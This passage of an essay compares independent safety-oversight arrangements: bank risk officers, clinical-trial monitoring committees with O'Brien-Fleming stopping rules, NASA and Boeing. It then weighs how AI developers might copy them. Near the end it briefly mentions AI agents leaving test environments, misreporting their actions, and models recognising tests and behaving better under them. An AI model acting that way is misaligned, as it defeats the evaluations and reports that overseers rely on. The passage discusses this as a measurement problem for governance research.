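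Banks with a higher index in one year had smaller falls of this kind in the next, and higher profits for their size. Those with a high index before the 2007–08 financial crisis also had fewer bad loans during it. The risk officer's pay is a measure of her authority because it shows how much the bank valued her compared with the executives she had to challenge.

In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks whose risk officer reported to the board had better share returns and profitability during the crisis than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Common measures of good governance, such as how many directors were independent, were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with worse performance. So whom the risk officer reported to seems to have mattered more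 than how independent the directors were.

Careful banks may simply choose stronger risk officers. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this problem by comparing each bank with itself over time, so banks that had always been cautious could not produce the result. They also used the previous year's index, which makes it less likely that a change in risk caused the change in the index. But a new chief executive who dislikes risk might both promote the risk officer and sell the bank's worst mortgages. The index would then rise and the bank's risk would fall, even if the risk officer had done nothing. The study could also understate the effect of risk officers if banks strengthen their risk staff because they are about to enter a dangerous business. Only an experiment could settle the question, and nobody has assigned risk officers to banks at random, as researchers did with pollution auditors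 in Gujarat.

In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) found that American banks that appointed chief risk officers went on to hold more of the new, complex derivatives that later caused large losses. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as mortgages or interest rates. The researchers argued that this happened because many risk officers saw their job as raising profits for a given level of risk, and because traders became less careful once a specialist was responsible for watching them. The same could happen at an AI company if engineers stopped worrying about a model because a safety team would test it.

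The studies may not contradict each other, because having a risk officer is different from having one with high rank and access to the directors. Banking also differs from AI because a risk officer protects the bank from its own losses, which gives shareholders good reason to want her to succeed. An AI safety researcher who objects to a model because it could harm strangers has less support from shareholders, even with the same title and reporting line.

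### The committee that sees the results first

Medicine has an arrangement in which experts can only advise, but their advice is usually followed. In a large trial, doctors give some patients a new treatment and others a placebo or the standard treatment, without knowing who gets which. Someone needs to check the results before the trial ends, because the treatment may be killing people, or may work so clearly that it is wrong to keep it from the comparison group. But if the company testing the treatment saw the results as they came in, it could stop the trial when they happened to look good.

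Clinical trials often have a data monitoring committee of doctors and statisticians who are not running the trial and have no financial stake in the treatment. At fixed intervals, a separate statistician shows them the results for each group of patients. The sponsor, which is the company or agency paying for the trial, does not see these results. The committee recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial, and the sponsor makes the formal decision.

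The sponsor is formally in charge but has agreed to remain uninformed, so it has little basis for overruling the committee. The committee therefore has most of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority. Executives at AI companies, by contrast, can see the test scores whenever they like.

The committee also agrees in advance how strong the evidence must be. Statisticians measure this with a score, z, the difference between the groups divided by the size of difference that chance typically produces. For a single test, they conventionally accept a difference as real when z is above 1.96 in either direction, which happens by chance 5% of the time when the treatment does nothing. If the committee checks the accumulating results five times and stops the trial whenever z passes 1.96, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%.

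O'Brien and Fleming proposed a stricter rule in *A Multiple Testing Procedure for Clinical Trials* (1979). With five equally spaced looks at the data, the critical value at look k is 2.04 × √(5/k), which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%.

| Look | Share of data collected | Critical value of z | Chance of a result this extreme at a single look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
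| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.84% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

An invented trial has two equal groups and will run until 200 patients have died. With equal groups, z is roughly the difference in deaths divided by the square root of total deaths. At the second look, 50 patients have died on the placebo and 30 on the drug, so z is 20/√80, or 2.24. That would be significant in a single test, but the critical value at this look is 3.23, so the trial continues. At the fourth look, the deaths are 95 and 65, so z is 30/√160, or 2.37. This is above the critical value of 2.28, so the committee has grounds to stop the trial.

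The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which began in 1978, followed almost this course. It gave 3,837 survivors of a heart attack either propranolol, a drug that slows the heart, or a placebo. Its monitoring board planned seven looks at the data with an O'Brien-Fleming boundary. At the second look, z was 2.24, far below the critical value of 3.86. At the sixth, in October 1981, z was 2.82, above the critical value of 2.23. The board recommended stopping, and the trial ended about nine months early. By then 7.2% of patients on propranolol had died, compared with 9.8% of those on the placebo.

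Besides applying the rule, members have to consider side effects, other trials and whether the data are reliable, and they can continue the trial after z crosses the line. They may also accept weaker evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. But everyone agreed on the line before anyone knew which answer it would favour. The managers at Thiokol and NASA, by contrast, argued the night before a launch about how much proof they needed.

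The design has weaknesses. The sponsor normally chooses and pays the members, although it is harder for them to favour the sponsor when the rule is already written down. Trials that stop early for benefit also tend to overestimate how well the treatment works, because they stop when the results look best.

### Copying these designs in AI

The table compares the arrangements. Banks differ a good deal, so the banking row describes the kind of risk officer Aebi and colleagues found at the more successful banks.

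| Design | Reporting line | Budget | Information | Power to stop | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle safety staff before 2003 | Mainly programme and centre managers | Largely from the programme | What the programme produced | Little in practice | Inquiries after accidents |
| Authority proposed after Columbia | Outside the shuttle programme | Headquarters | Its own hazard analyses | Refuse waivers; check readiness to launch | Yearly reports to Congress on progress |
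| NASA's technical authorities | Up to the centre director | Independent of projects | Access from within projects | Formal dissent, which goes up the line | Rules published |
| Boeing's representatives | Boeing managers, with duties to the FAA | Boeing | Design and test data | Withhold approval | Survey became public through a whistleblower |
| Bank risk officer | Board of directors | The bank | The bank's loans and trades | Varies | Little |
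| Trial monitoring committee | Advises the sponsor | The sponsor | Results the sponsor cannot see | Recommendation, usually followed | Trial results and reasons for stopping |

A monitoring committee would be the most interesting design to copy. Before a training run, a developer could agree with outside experts on which results would pause it, and let the experts see those results before the project's managers did. OpenAI already sets threshold scores in advance, but they do not bind its advisory group.

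AI researchers have no agreed measure of harm comparable to the deaths counted in the heart trial. They could count how often an agent leaves its test environment or misreports its actions, but nobody knows how many such events make a disaster likely. Unlike a drug, a model may also learn to recognise a test and behave better in it.

Developers also make too few releases to show whether a veto reduces serious accidents. Suppose each release has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident, and a new veto would halve that. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 2,300 releases with the veto and 2,300 without it to have a good chance of detecting the improvement. Developers will never make that many under comparable conditions. Minor failures are common enough to count, so a stopping rule could work for those. A committee could also learn whether a new safeguard reduces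 them.

The heart trial's board met about every six months to review the same drug. In six months, an AI developer may train a model, release it and start on its successor. A committee of part-time experts would be too slow unless it had permanent staff or a rule that automatically paused a training run. Findings about one model may also not apply to the next, whereas NASA's engineers could study the same O-ring design for years.

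Regulators also help enforce several of these designs. The FAA can ground an aircraft, and a drug company that ignored its monitoring committee would have to explain this to the regulator when it applied for approval. In the United States, frontier models don't need a regulator's approval before release. Unless a contract or law prevented it, a developer could therefore change its monitoring committee's stopping rule halfway through a training run, or close the committee as easily as Google closed its advisory council.
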